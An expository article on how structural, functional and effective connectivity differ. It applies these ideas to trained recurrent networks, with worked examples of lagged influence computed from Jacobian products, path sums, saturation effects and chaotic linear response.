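# Known weights and effective lagged influence in trained neural networks

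## What do structural, functional and effective connectivity mean?

An artificial neural network is a program made of many simple units, each of which holds a number and passes it to other units. Every connection between two units has a weight, which multiplies the number passed along it. Training adjusts the weights until the network does its task well. After that the weights stay fixed, and anyone who has the network's file can read all of them. The file does not list how strongly one unit affects another one step or ten steps later while the network runs.

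Neuroscientists have faced a related problem since the 1960s with less information, because they can record the activity of nerve cells or brain regions but can rarely see the full wiring. They distinguish three meanings of "connectivity". Structural connectivity is the set of physical links. Functional connectivity is statistical dependence between recorded activities, such as a correlation. Effective connectivity is the influence that one element exerts on another. All three terms also apply to artificial networks, although researchers disagree about what effective connectivity covers.

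### A recurrent network in one equation

Lag matters most in a recurrent network, whose units feed back into one another and so carry information from one time step to the next. The simplest kind follows a single rule:

h(t+1) = φ(W h(t) + U x(t+1) + b)

Here h(t) is the list of activations at time step t, one number per unit, and x(t+1) is the input at the next step, such as the next word of a sentence coded as numbers. The weight matrix W holds the connections among the units. Its entry W_ij multiplies the activation of unit j to give that unit's contribution to unit i, so row i holds the weights into unit i and column j holds the weights out of unit j. A second matrix, U, holds the weights from the input to the units. The bias b adds a constant to each unit. The weighted activations, the weighted input and the bias add up to the unit's pre-activation, which the activation function φ turns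 into the new activation. φ is often tanh, an S-shaped curve that hardly changes small numbers and levels off at 1 and −1 for large ones. The lag is the number of steps between a change in one unit and its effect on another, and each pass through the equation takes one step.

A network of four units is enough to show how the three kinds of connectivity differ. Suppose φ returns its input unchanged, all biases are zero, and unit 1 receives a new random number at every step. Unit 1 connects to units 2 and 3 with a weight of 0.8 each, and unit 2 connects to unit 4 with a weight of 0.5. All other weights are zero.

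| From → to | Weight | Correlation at the same step | Correlation one step later | Effect of adding 0.1 to the first unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 → 2 | 0.8 | 0 | 1 | 0.08 after one step |
| 2 → 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | none |
| 1 → 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 after two steps |
| 3 → 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | none |

Units 2 and 3 always hold the same number because both copy unit 1, but neither affects the other. Unit 1 affects unit 4 through unit 2, even though the weight between units 1 and 4 is zero and their activations at any one moment are unrelated.

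### From spike trains to brain scans

The idea of effective connectivity is older than brain scanning. *Analysing connectivity with Granger causality and dynamic causal modelling* (Friston, Moran and Seth, 2013) traces it to Gerstein and Perkel, who in 1969 were trying to interpret spike trains (sequences of neuron firing times) from several cells at once. *Dynamics of Neuronal Firing Correlation* (Aertsen, Gerstein and colleagues, 1989) gave the term a working definition.

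Aertsen and colleagues recorded two neurons, a and b, while repeating a stimulus many times. For every pair of moments after the stimulus began, they counted how often neuron a fired at the first moment and neuron b at the second. Some of these coincidences occur only because the stimulus drives both cells, so they subtracted the count expected if each cell followed the stimulus independently, then divided the remainder by the product of the two cells' standard deviations. They used the term "effective connectivity" for the smallest circuit model that would reproduce any remaining correlation.

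The circuit could take two basic forms. If b tended to fire at a short, precise delay after a, they drew a direct connection. If the excess coincidences fell on both sides of zero delay, they drew an input shared by both cells. They inferred a direct connection between two cells in the rat's cochlear nucleus, an early relay for sound. For a pair in the cat's visual cortex, they inferred a circuit that included neurons nobody had recorded.

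Aertsen and colleagues cautioned that such a circuit does not necessarily match the anatomy, because more than one arrangement of cells can produce the same correlations. A statement of effective connectivity is therefore shorthand for a whole class of equivalent circuits. They measured the strength of a direct connection from a to b, its "efficacy", as the probability that b fires given that a has fired, minus the probability that b fires given that a has not. They thought this number had meaning only under the circuit one assumes. The same calculation can be done for two cells with a shared input, but they warned that the result is then meaningless. They also tried the method on simulated neurons whose wiring they had set, and recovered that wiring.

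Aertsen and colleagues observed that effective connectivity in the cochlear nucleus rose and fell within tens of milliseconds of the stimulus. Synapses might change strength that fast, but the same data would fit either a small circuit whose connections vary or a large circuit whose connections are constant. They held that both descriptions are always logically possible. The owner of a trained network knows that it is a large circuit with constant connections. Someone who recorded only a handful of its units could still see the coupling between them appear to shift from moment to moment.

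The vocabulary then took its present form in brain imaging. Sporns (2007), in *Brain connectivity*, describes the three kinds and credits the distinction to a 1994 paper by the neuroscientist Karl Friston. Each kind can be written as a matrix. The structural matrix is sparse, because most pairs of regions have no link, and directed, because a link from j to i does not imply one from i to j. The functional matrix, as Sporns defines it, is full and symmetric, because any two regions have some correlation and a correlation has no direction. The effective matrix is full but not symmetric.

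In imaging work, functional connectivity is often the Pearson correlation between two regions' signals. Stephan, Fink and Marshall (2007), in *Mechanisms of hemispheric specialization*, note that such a correlation may arise because X influences Y, Y influences X, each influences the other, or a third variable drives both. Choosing among these explanations requires a causal model, and researchers have proposed several. For that reason, Stephan and colleagues write, effective connectivity has no single mathematical definition.

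### Does prediction count as influence?

Friston and colleagues divide functional connectivity into undirected measures, such as correlation, which don't depend on the order of events, and directed measures, which do. The directed measures include Granger causality, which tests whether the past of one series improves the prediction of another beyond what the second series' own past provides, and transfer entropy, which expresses a similar quantity in bits. Both measure dependence between recorded series. Effective connectivity, in their usage, always rests on an explicit model of how hidden activity in one place changes activity elsewhere. Stephan and Friston (2010) make the same distinction between functional and effective connectivity in *Analyzing effective connectivity with fMRI*.

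Many authors draw the line between functional and effective connectivity elsewhere. Sporns lists Granger causality and transfer entropy among the methods for extracting effective connectivity, reasoning that causes come before their effects. *Transfer entropy* (Vicente, Wibral and colleagues, 2010) has "model-free measure of effective connectivity" in its subtitle, which is a contradiction in terms under Friston's definition. It also lists Granger causality, alongside Friston's own method, among earlier attempts to determine effective connectivity. When a paper reports "effective" connectivity, readers therefore have to check the method to know what was measured.

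The last row of the table above shows why the choice of word matters. The activation of unit 3 perfectly predicts that of unit 4 one step ahead, and unit 4's own past doesn't improve the prediction. A test of that pair alone would therefore produce an arrow from 3 to 4, even though unit 3 has no influence on unit 4 and only holds the same number as unit 2, which does drive it. Adding unit 2 to the analysis removes this false arrow, but also the true one from 2 to 4, because unit 2 adds no information once unit 3 is in the model. Units that nearly duplicate each other would cause a milder version of the same problem.

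The narrower usage seems better for trained networks. A neuroscientist who has only recordings may have to accept prediction as the closest available substitute for influence. Someone who can access the network itself can change unit 3 and see that unit 4 does not change, so they have no reason to substitute prediction for influence.

### A direct rate or a total response?

Researchers who agree that effective connectivity means causal influence can still use the term for different quantities. The most popular approach in Friston's tradition is dynamic causal modelling. It treats brain regions as hidden variables that influence one another, adds a second model of how their activity produces the scanner's signal, and fits both models jointly. The analyst usually specifies several candidate circuits and prefers the one that best balances accuracy and simplicity. Friston and colleagues see this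 as the modern version of the older search for the simplest circuit diagram.

*Spectral dynamic causal modeling* (Novelli, Friston and Razi, 2024) explains for beginners a common form of the method, in which the activity x of the regions obeys dx/dt = A x + v, where v stands for spontaneous fluctuations. For two regions without fluctuations, the equation for region 1 is dx₁/dt = a₁₁x₁ + a₁₂x₂. The entry a₁₂ is the effective connectivity from region 2 to region 1. It is the rate, in hertz (change per second), at which region 1 begins to respond to region 2 while everything else stays fixed. If a₁₂ is 0.5 and region 2's activity is 1, region 1's activity starts rising from zero at 0.5 per second. The entry a₁₂ is a partial derivative, and the matrix A is a Jacobian, which contains these derivatives for every pair of regions.

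a₁₂ does not include what happens after that first moment, which depends on other entries. Once region 2 becomes inactive, the activity of region 1 decays at a rate that depends only on a₁₁. The standard software starts from an a₁₁ of −0.5 hertz, at which activity falls by about 63% in two seconds. In a larger system, the effect would meanwhile have spread to other regions and perhaps come back.

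A stimulation study captures influence along every route, because the experimenter disturbs one place and records what happens elsewhere. Sporns cites Massimini and colleagues, who in 2005 applied magnetic pulses to the cortex and recorded the response with electrodes on the scalp. The response spread much less widely in non-REM sleep than in waking, which they described as a breakdown of "effective connectivity". The brain's wiring is much the same in both states, so this is also an early example of influence changing without a matching change in structure.

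In the four-unit network, the direct influence between units 1 and 4 is zero, because signals between them must pass through unit 2. The total influence at lag two is 0.4, the product of the two weights along that path. At lag one, direct and total influence are the same, because a signal can cross only one connection per step. Brain recordings have no lag at which the two are sure to match, because activity may cross many synapses between samples.

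In dynamic causal modelling, one region's influence on another can depend on context. Stephan and colleagues describe a version for task experiments: dx/dt = (A + Σ uⱼB⁽ʲ⁾) x + C u, where each u is an experimental input such as a picture or an instruction to attend. The matrix C gives the inputs' direct effect on the regions. The matrices B⁽ʲ⁾ describe how each input changes the coupling between regions, so the coupling can differ between tasks even though the anatomy does not change.

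The second idea is that influence differs from correlation. Because the model has explicit equations, one can calculate the correlations that a given A would produce. Novelli and colleagues did this and found that changing one entry of A can alter the correlation between every pair of regions. The pairs whose correlations change most need not be the pairs whose coupling changed most, so a map of altered correlations is a poor guide to which couplings changed.

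### The three terms in a trained network

Structural connectivity is the easiest of the three to carry over from brains to trained networks. It consists of W, U, b and the architecture (which units can connect). The network's file gives the exact size and sign of every link, whereas tracing fibres through a brain gives anatomists an incomplete picture of where the links run.

In *Functional Connectomes of Neural Networks*, Songdechakraiwut and Wu (2024) compare a network's weights to the white-matter fibres between brain regions and measure functional connectivity with the standard method from functional brain imaging. They trained image classifiers, ran held-out images through them, and recorded the activation of each hidden unit (a unit between input and output) for every image. The strength of the functional connection between two units is the absolute value of the correlation between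 their activations across images. The full table of these strengths is the network's "functional connectome". These were feedforward networks, in which signals run once from input to output, so images take the place of time points and the connectome has neither lag nor direction.

Songdechakraiwut and Wu asked whether connectomes reflect how a network was trained. For each of three image collections, they trained 20 networks with plain training and 20 with each of three common techniques against overfitting. They described each connectome by the clusters and loops that remain as one removes correlations from weakest to strongest. They then used an algorithm to group the networks without giving it the training methods, and measured purity, the share of networks trained by the most common method in their group. Networks trained with batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training,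 separated from the plain ones with a purity of 1.00 on all three collections. When the algorithm grouped networks from all four methods at once, purity was between 0.78 and 0.88.

In their second experiment, Songdechakraiwut and Wu built a separate connectome for each class of image (one for handwritten zeros, one for ones, and so on) and sorted 200 of these connectomes into ten groups. Purity, the fraction of connectomes that belong to the most common class in their group, was between 0.46 and 0.57. They compare this with a chance level of 0.1, which is too low, because even random groups of equal size would score about 0.2 by this measure. The result is still well above 0.2, and within any one network all ten connectomes come from the same weights. The pattern of correlations therefore depends on the images the network is given as well as on its trained weights.

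A functional connectome measures correlation, however, not influence. The network for handwritten digits has two hidden layers, with 128 and 64 units, and units in the same layer are not connected to each other. Of the 18,336 pairs in its connectome, 10,144 (55%) lie within a layer, so neither unit can affect the other, however strong their correlation. This is not a flaw when the method is used to tell networks apart, but it would be a serious one for anyone who read the entries as effects.

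Effective connectivity in a trained network means the response to a perturbation. To measure it, one runs the network on some input, runs it again on the same input with a small amount added to unit j at time t, and subtracts the first run from the second. The difference in unit i at time t+τ is the effect of j on i at lag τ, over all paths. No experimenter can replay a brain with exactly the same state and input. The network's own equation also serves as the explicit causal model that effective connectivity requires, and it needs no fitting. For very small perturbations, one can calculate the effect from derivatives without the second run. The calculation uses the one-step Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of each unit's next activation with respect to each unit's present one, which has the same role as A in dynamic causal modelling.

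Researchers have not settled how the three kinds of connectivity relate in brains. The philosophers of science Colombo and Weinberger (2017) note in *Discovering Brain Mechanisms Using Network Analysis and Causal Modeling* that even the best causal methods in neuroscience make little use of anatomical data. They quote a neuroscientist's remark that biologists have long known the 302 neurons and more than 7,000 connections of the roundworm *C. elegans* but can hardly predict what the worm will do.

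Stephan and colleagues argue that even perfect anatomy would not be enough, because one would also have to know how strong each connection is, whether its effect is linear, and how long the effect takes. The owner of a trained network knows all three: the strengths are in W, the nonlinearity is φ, and every connection takes one step. If W, φ and b are all known, what else is needed to determine how much unit j affects unit i a few steps later?

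## How is lagged influence computed when every weight is known?

Besides the weights and biases, the calculation needs the network's state at time t and the inputs that arrive over the next few steps. These matter because φ is usually a curve, and a unit on a flat part of the curve barely responds to a change that would have a large effect on a steeper part. A unit's slope is the derivative of φ at its current pre-activation. A slope of 0.5 means that a small change in the pre-activation changes the activation by half as much. A unit whose slope is near zero is saturated. The weights, biases, state and inputs together determine every slope, and the rest of the calculation is multiplication and addition.

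### One step

Let a_i(t+1) stand for the pre-activation of unit i, so that h_i(t+1) = φ(a_i(t+1)). Suppose someone adds a small amount δ to the activation of unit j at time t and leaves everything else alone. The pre-activation of unit i changes by W_ij δ, and its activation changes by that amount times its slope, φ′(a_i(t+1)). Dividing by δ gives one entry of the one-step Jacobian:

J_ij(t) = φ′(a_i(t+1)) W_ij

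The whole matrix is J(t) = D(t+1) W, where D(t+1) has the slopes of the receiving units on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying by D(t+1) scales each row of W by the slope of one receiving unit, so when unit i saturates, all of row i in J(t) shrinks towards zero. Other units then have little effect on unit i at that step, however large the weights are. The slope of the sending unit does not appear because δ is added to that unit's activation after φ is applied.

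In *A mathematical analysis of the effects of Hebbian learning rules*, Siri, Berry and colleagues (2007) derived the same expression for networks with random initial weights. They turned each Jacobian into a "graph of linear influences", with an arrow from j to i wherever the corresponding entry is nonzero. The weights in their model stay constant for long stretches, but the graph can change from one step to the next because it depends on the current state. The influence an arrow represents can be very weak even when the corresponding weight is large.

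For tanh the slope is 1 − h², so it can be computed from the activation h without storing the pre-activation. The slope is 1 when the activation is 0 and falls to 0.19 when the activation is 0.9. Another common activation function, ReLU, returns positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Its slope is either 1 or 0, so it either leaves each row of W unchanged or sets it to zero.

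### Several steps

A small change to the state at time t, written as a list of changes δh(t), becomes J(t) δh(t) one step later and J(t+1) J(t) δh(t) after two. Continuing to lag τ gives

∂h(t+τ)/∂h(t) = J(t+τ−1) ⋯ J(t+1) J(t)

The entry in row i and column j of this product is the lagged influence of unit j on unit i. The earliest Jacobian is on the right because it acts first. The rule holds for any recurrence h(t+1) = F(h(t), x(t)) with a differentiable F, the general form that Al Mubasher and Awad (2026) use for step-by-step recurrent models in *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*. Gates change the entries in J but not how the matrices are multiplied.

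People who train recurrent networks have long known that this product can make training difficult, because error signals pass back through it. *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (2012) compares it to a product of ordinary numbers, which can shrink to zero or grow without limit. Each Jacobian can stretch a change by at most the largest slope times the largest stretch W can produce, so influence must decay with lag if this bound stays below one. *On orthogonality and learning recurrent networks with long term dependencies* (2017) notes that W applies the same gain at every step, whereas the slope matrix depends on the data and typically shrinks what passes through it.

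If φ returns its input unchanged, every slope is 1, every Jacobian equals W, and the product is W to the power τ. The four-unit network in the previous section was like this, so its lag-two influence of 0.4 is an entry of W². Using W to the power τ for a network with curved activation functions assumes that every slope is 1, which is true of tanh units only when their pre-activations are exactly zero.

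In an intermediate case, the network has settled into a steady state and its slopes have stopped changing, so J is constant and the product becomes J to the power τ. Influence at every lag can then be computed from one matrix, but that matrix is still J rather than W. *Transient Signal Propagation in Heterogeneous Networks under Various Inputs* (2025) examines how, near such states, the weights and each node's own dynamics jointly shape the response between a particular source and target.

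This takes little computation. To find the influence of one unit on all the others, one starts with a list that has a 1 for that unit and zeros elsewhere, then multiplies it by each Jacobian in turn. With 100 units, this takes about 10,000 multiplications per step, and following all 100 units at once takes about a million. Computing how the state would respond to a change in each recurrent *weight* takes far more. *Massive Redundancy in Gradient Transport Enables Sparse Online Learning* (2026) carries these sensitivities forward with the same slopes and weights, and estimates that this takes on the order of n⁴ operations per step, or 100 million for 100 units.

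### The same product as a sum over paths

Writing out the multiplication shows where an influence comes from. At lag two, the influence of j on i is

Σ_k φ′(a_i(t+2)) W_ik φ′(a_k(t+1)) W_kj

There is one term for each unit k through which the change could have travelled. At lag τ there is one term for each path that starts at k₀ = j, ends at k_τ = i, and crosses one connection per step:

influence of j on i = Σ_paths ( W_{k₁k₀} ⋯ W_{k_τ k_(τ−1)} ) × ( φ′(a_{k₁}(t+1)) ⋯ φ′(a_{k_τ}(t+τ)) )

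Training fixes the weights in the first bracket. The slopes in the second depend on the state and the input, and the formula uses each slope's value when the change reaches that unit. In a fully connected network of 100 units, 100 million paths of length five connect each pair of units, and the matrix product sums their contributions without listing the paths.

Cessac and Sepulchre (2004) gave a path sum of this form in *Stable resonances and signal propagation in a chaotic network of coupled units*. They were interested in signals of any kind on networks with limited capacity, and their example was a relay in a communications network. A relay with many links can be so close to saturation that it passes on little of what it receives. The traffic then goes through units with weaker links, which become temporary hubs that a map of the links would not show.

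Their formula differs from the one above only in its state variable, which is the pre-activation u and follows u_i(t+1) = Σ_j W_ij f(u_j(t)) in the notation used here. A change to u_j passes through unit j's own activation function before it reaches any weight, so each step uses the sending unit's slope. Each path therefore includes the slope of the source and leaves out the slope of the target. (Their general expression for the Jacobian has the receiving unit's slope, but this looks like a slip, since their path formula and the derivative of their own equation both have the sender's.) To convert their figure into an influence between activations, one multiplies by the target's slope at the end and divides by the source's slope at the start.

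### A path through one relay

Suppose a network has three tanh units, A, B and C, with no biases. The weight from A to B is 2.0, the weight from B to C is 1.5, and all other weights are zero. When every pre-activation is 0, every tanh slope is 1, so the lag-two influence of A on C is 2.0 × 1.5 = 3.0, even though A and C are not directly connected.

Now suppose that B receives an external input of 3 at the step when the change from A arrives. B's activation rises to 0.995 and its slope falls to 0.0099. One step later, B's high activation gives C a pre-activation of 1.49, which cuts C's slope to 0.183. The influence of A on C becomes

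2.0 × 1.5 × 0.0099 × 0.183 ≈ 0.005

This is more than 500 times smaller than before, though the weights are the same. Most of the loss occurs at B, but C accounts for a further factor of about five even though it received no external input. Saturation in one unit can push the next unit towards the flat part of its own curve.

The two slope conventions give different answers here. Cessac and Sepulchre's version uses the slopes of A and B, which are 1 and 0.0099, and gives about 0.03. Both numbers are correct. The larger one measures the change in the signal arriving at C, and the smaller one measures the change in C's output. Comparing two studies therefore requires knowing which variable each one perturbed and which it measured.

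### Paths that cancel

We now add a fourth unit, D, with a weight of 2.0 from A to D and −1.5 from D to C. (The slope matrix is always written with its time step, as D(t), to distinguish it from the unit.) A change in A now reaches C by two paths at the same time. At rest, the paths contribute 3.0 and −3.0, so A has no influence on C at lag two. The table gives the result for different external inputs.

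| External input | Slope of B | Slope of D | Slope of C | Path through B | Path through D | Total influence of A on C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3.0 | −3.0 | 0 |
| 3 to D only | 1 | 0.0099 | 0.183 | 0.549 | −0.005 | 0.54 |
| 3 to B only | 0.0099 | 1 | 0.183 | 0.005 | −0.549 | −0.54 |
| 3 to B and D | 0.0099 | 0.0099 | 1 | 0.03 | −0.03 | 0 |

Saturating D weakens both paths because it also lowers the slope of C. One path almost disappears, while the other keeps about a fifth of its strength, so they no longer cancel and the total rises from 0 to 0.54. The slope of a tanh unit never exceeds 1, so saturation can only weaken an individual path, but it can strengthen the total or, as in the third row, reverse its sign.

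The first and last rows both have a total of zero, but for different reasons. At rest, A strongly affects both B and D, and the effects cancel at C. When both relays are saturated, little of the change gets past B and D. Someone who measured only C's response to A could not tell these cases apart. The separate terms of the path sum do distinguish them, as does the one-step influence of A on B, which is 2.0 at rest and about 0.02 under saturation.

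Exact cancellation needs finely matched weights, which I chose to make the arithmetic simple.

Partial cancellation is much more common, because a unit in a large network receives changes along many paths with mixed signs. *Linear response in neuronal networks* (Cessac, 2019) describes the same effect in a model of nerve cells, where the contributions of different paths may add up or interfere, depending on both the weights and the cells' resting voltages.

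### Direct and total influence

A signal crosses one connection per step in this kind of network, so every direct influence has a lag of one, and its size is the corresponding entry of J(t). At longer lags, all influence is indirect, including a unit's effect on itself. For example, a unit with a slope of 1 and a weight of 0.9 onto itself keeps 81% of a change after two steps, but this effect is indirect because it passes through the unit's state at the step in between.

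One unit can influence another directly at one lag and indirectly at a different lag. If the three-unit network also had a weight of 0.4 from A to C, the influence of A on C at rest would be 0.4 at lag one, all of it direct, and 3.0 at lag two, all of it indirect. A brief nudge to A would produce these effects one after the other. If A were instead held slightly above its usual value, the effects would overlap, and from the second step onwards C would change by 3.4 times as much as A. A figure for the influence of A on C is therefore incomplete without the lag and the duration of the perturbation.

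Other networks have direct influences at longer lags. In *Machine Learning Link Inference of Noisy Delay-coupled Networks with Opto-Electronic Experimental Tests*, Banerjee, Hart and colleagues (2020) worked with oscillators whose links delay signals. The delay was typically 1.4 milliseconds, or 34 sampling intervals, so a change in one oscillator directly affected a linked one at lag 34. A long lag here is not evidence that a signal passed through an intermediary.

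### Small and large perturbations

A derivative describes the effect of an infinitesimal change, but a finite perturbation can move units to parts of their activation curves where the slopes are different. The table shows how much the predicted and actual changes can differ in the three-unit network. The predicted change is the derivative multiplied by the change to A, and the actual change comes from running the network with and without that change.

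| State of B | Change to A | Predicted change in C | Actual change in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| At rest | +0.01 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| At rest | +0.5 | 1.5 | 0.815 |
| Input of 3 | +1 | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| Input of 3 | −1 | −0.005 | −0.089 |

The prediction in the second row is impossible, since C cannot exceed 1. In the last row, lowering A by 1 pulls B back from saturation, so C moves about 16 times as far as predicted from the derivative. When the derivative at a saturated unit is near zero, small changes have little effect, but large ones may still matter.

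*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives a similar example with a single curve. As the input goes from 0 to 1, the output rises by 0.993, but the slope at the end is only 0.034, so a method based on that slope would rate the input as nearly irrelevant. The paper instead describes averaging the slope between the starting and final inputs. With enough points, this average times the change in input gives the full rise in output.

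The problem affects research on large language models. To measure how much a component contributes to an output, researchers can use activation patching, which replaces the component's activation with one from another run and records how the output changes. Doing this for every component takes a lot of compute, so many use attribution patching, which estimates all the effects from derivatives in a single backward pass. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found that this shortcut can miss components with real effects, and proposed changes that reduce these misses. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) suggests keeping the shortcut as a first screen, flagging the estimates that look unreliable, and correcting only those, using second derivatives, which measure how fast the first derivatives change.

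In *Mechanistic Tomography*, Erramilli (2026) derives a limit on the gap between the measured response per unit of perturbation and the derivative. One part of the limit grows in proportion to the size of the perturbation, because a larger change meets more curvature. Another grows as the perturbation shrinks, because any error in the measured difference is divided by a smaller number. An intermediate size is therefore best for estimating the derivative, and giving both runs the same inputs cancels the variation they share. With an ordinary recurrent network, where both runs can start from the same state, the remaining error is mostly rounding.

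Sometimes the derivative is wrong by roughly the same factor everywhere, and a few real perturbations are enough to estimate it. In one of Erramilli's tests, a single fitted factor raised the share of variation that the derivatives explained in new perturbations from 82% to 96%. A single factor would not correct the last two rows of the table, where the derivative is about four times too large in one direction and 16 times too small in the other.

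The effects of large perturbations also don't always add up. In the four-unit network at rest, raising A by 0.5 has no effect on C, because the two paths cancel. An input of 3 to D lowers C by 0.90. If the effects were additive, doing both would also lower C by 0.90, but C falls by only 0.34, because the saturated D no longer offsets the path through B. Erramilli handles such cases by measuring the effects of pairs of components as well as single ones, but recommends this only when the simpler description fails on perturbations it was not fitted to.

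### Chaotic networks and averages

In a chaotic network, even a tiny perturbation eventually becomes large. Cessac writes its effect as the Jacobian product plus a remainder, and notes that the remainder is not negligible in the chaotic case because the network keeps amplifying the difference between the perturbed and unperturbed runs. In the eight-unit network that Cessac and Sepulchre simulated, small differences grew by an average of about 17% per step (the largest Lyapunov exponent was 0.158). At that rate, a difference of 0.001 would reach 1 after about 44 steps. The Jacobian product would keep growing after that, but the real difference could not, because the units' outputs are bounded.

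Cessac and Sepulchre therefore average the Jacobian product over a long run. The average describes the mean response to a weak signal. According to a theory by the mathematical physicist David Ruelle, it stays bounded at every lag, even though the product along a single run does not. The theory assumes a particularly well-behaved kind of chaos. Cessac and Sepulchre could not prove that their network met this condition, but they checked that the size of the computed response did not depend on the length of the run.

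The average lagged influence depends on whether the one-step Jacobians are multiplied before or after averaging. Suppose the three-unit network spends half its time at rest and half with an input of 3 to B. The lag-two influence of A on C is 3.0 at rest and 0.005 with the input, so its average is 1.50. Averaging the one-step Jacobians first and then multiplying them gives 0.90, which is too low because B and C tend to be responsive at the same times, and separate averages lose that information. Siri and colleagues make the more general point that the weight of a path depends on correlations between the saturation of the units along it.

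Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026), in *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, averaged one-step Jacobians but tested longer lags separately. They worked with a simulated zebrafish larva whose circuit of 36 units is fully known, and called the averaged Jacobian the "effective connectivity matrix". Slopes vanish in saturation, and any single state might happen to saturate some unit, so they averaged over 11 states. In each state, the external inputs were zero and all 36 units had the same value, which ranged from 0 to 1 across the states. However, a working circuit may never reach a state in which all its units are equal, so the average need not match the influence at any moment of normal operation.

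For longer lags, they activated one unit at a time, or all of them at once, and ran the simulation for 256 one-millisecond steps. One group of units shows why the one-step matrix would not have been enough. With its sensory input held fixed, each of these units keeps 99% of a change from one step to the next while the fish rests and 99.8% while it swims. After 256 steps, about 8% of the change remains at rest and about 60% during swimming.

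## How much can influence change while the weights stay fixed?

The formula J(t) = D(t+1) W limits how much influence can vary at a single step. Because a tanh slope is positive and never exceeds 1, the one-step influence of unit j on unit i can almost vanish, but it cannot exceed W_ij in magnitude or take the opposite sign. The same slope scales every weight into unit i, so if W_ij is twice W_ik, unit j has twice as much influence on unit i as unit k does in every state. A network of 100 units therefore has only 100 slopes to scale its 10,000 recurrent weights.

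Over several steps these limits matter much less, because small differences in slope compound. For example, a single tanh unit with a weight of 1 onto itself rests at 0 when it has no input. Its slope there is 1, so a very small change to its activation persists almost undiminished. With the same weight, a constant input of 0.011 moves the resting activation to about 0.31 and lowers the slope to 0.90, so only about 0.5% of a small change is left after 50 steps.

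Whether real networks behave like this depends on the states they visit. Much of the evidence comes from networks with random weights.

### Detecting a faint signal in a chaotic network

Cessac and Sepulchre studied an untrained, chaotic network of eight units with random weights between all of them. Its activation function was tanh(gx) with a gain g of 3.5, so a unit near zero multiplies a small signal by up to 3.5. They asked whether a weak signal added to one unit could still be detected in another.

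Chaos soon hides the signal on a single run, so they averaged the Jacobian product over a long run. This average is the network's linear response, the shift in a unit's average activity in proportion to a weak disturbance. If we nudged unit j at a million different moments and measured how far unit i had moved τ steps after each nudge, much of each difference would depend on the network's exact state when the nudge arrived. This part largely cancels in the average. Cessac compares what remains to heat in a fluid, which flows in proportion to the temperature gradient even though nobody can predict the path of one molecule.

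In practice they added a faint wave to unit j and ran the network for about 26 million steps at each frequency. They then multiplied the activity of unit i by a wave of the same frequency and averaged, which cancels anything out of step with the signal. The result is the susceptibility, the size of the response in i relative to the signal in j. It combines the pair's average influences χ(τ) at every lag:

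susceptibility at frequency ω = Σ_τ χ(τ) e^{iωτ}

The i in the exponent is the square root of −1, and ω is in radians per step, so one cycle takes 2π/ω steps. The exponential shifts each influence by its lag. In the previous section's example, unit A influences unit C by 0.4 at lag one and 3.0 at lag two. If A rises and falls slowly, the two effects add up to 3.4. If A alternates between high and low at every step, the two effects reach C with opposite signs and give 2.6. At some frequencies, called resonances, the contributions from many paths and lags reinforce one another and the response peaks.

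Cessac and Sepulchre compared the effects of unit 3 on itself, unit 5 on unit 4, and unit 1 on unit 7. All three had narrow peaks at nearly the same frequencies, which were multiples of about one cycle per 38 steps. The heights and widths of these peaks differed between pairs, and other peaks depended strongly on which unit sent the signal and which received it. A narrow peak means that the response to a single nudge dies away slowly.

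### Why correlations miss part of the response

Recording the undisturbed network would be a much easier way to find these resonances, but it works for only some of them. A chaotic network settles onto a limited set of states, its attractor. Any nudge has a part that points along the attractor and a part that points away from it. The first part moves the network to a state it would have reached at some other time anyway, so the response resembles the network's ordinary fluctuations and can be inferred from their correlations. The second part pushes the network off the attractor, into a state it never reaches unaided. The network quickly returns, but an undisturbed recording contains no example of that return.

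Ruelle's theory predicts that the resonances of the first part are the same for every pair of units, while those of the second can differ. Cessac and Sepulchre checked this by estimating the frequency and decay rate of each resonance. In the correlations, these values agreed across pairs within the error bars. The susceptibilities had the same resonances plus others that varied with the pair. The part of the response that distinguishes one connection from another therefore could not have been found from correlations alone.

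Correlations also give little information about the direction of influence. Cessac and Sepulchre, in *Transmitting a signal by amplitude modulation in a chaotic network*, studied a second random network of nine units, numbered 0 to 8, and published its whole weight matrix. The correlation of unit 1 with unit 3 is the correlation of 3 with 1 run backwards in time, so both have the same strength at every frequency. The responses, however, depend on direction. With a signal of about 2.5 steps per cycle, unit 3 drives unit 1 but not the reverse.

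Judging by the weights, one would expect the reverse. The matrix has a weight of 0.644 from unit 1 to unit 3 but none from 3 to 1, so a signal from 3 can reach 1 only through other units, and the shortest path is through unit 8. Responses to a single kick also lasted much longer than the correlations did, so using the correlations to estimate how long one unit can affect another would give too short a time.

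The comparison slightly favors susceptibilities because the correlations have coarser frequency resolution. Rounding errors grow in a chaotic simulation, and Cessac and Sepulchre calculated that this limits a correlation to about 240 usable steps. Their susceptibilities could separate frequencies about 17 times closer together. Some narrow peaks may therefore be missing from the correlation curves only because the curves are too coarse, and for most peaks in this second network they could not say which kind of resonance was involved. The evidence for pair-specific resonances is stronger in the eight-unit network, where they fitted each resonance.

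### A different network at each frequency

Each unit in the nine-unit network receives exactly four connections, and the gain is 3. Cessac and Sepulchre drew a separate map of the responses between all pairs at each of several frequencies, and the maps looked like different networks. Three possible senders to unit 5 show how large the changes were:

| Sender | Weight to unit 5 | Response at 50 steps per cycle | Response at 5 steps per cycle |
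|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 0 | 0 | strong | weak |
| Unit 5 itself | 0 | weak | weak |
| Unit 6 | −1.312 | weak | strong |

The weight from unit 6 to unit 5 is the largest in the matrix, yet at the slower frequency unit 5 hardly responds to unit 6. It does respond to unit 0, whose only outgoing connection goes to unit 1. To test this, Cessac and Sepulchre sent a wave whose strength slowly rose and fell, and tried to recover that pattern at unit 5 by averaging over a million steps at a time. At 50 steps per cycle, they recovered the pattern with some distortion when the wave came from unit 0 or 1, but when it came from unit 5 or 6 the result looked no different from a run without a signal.

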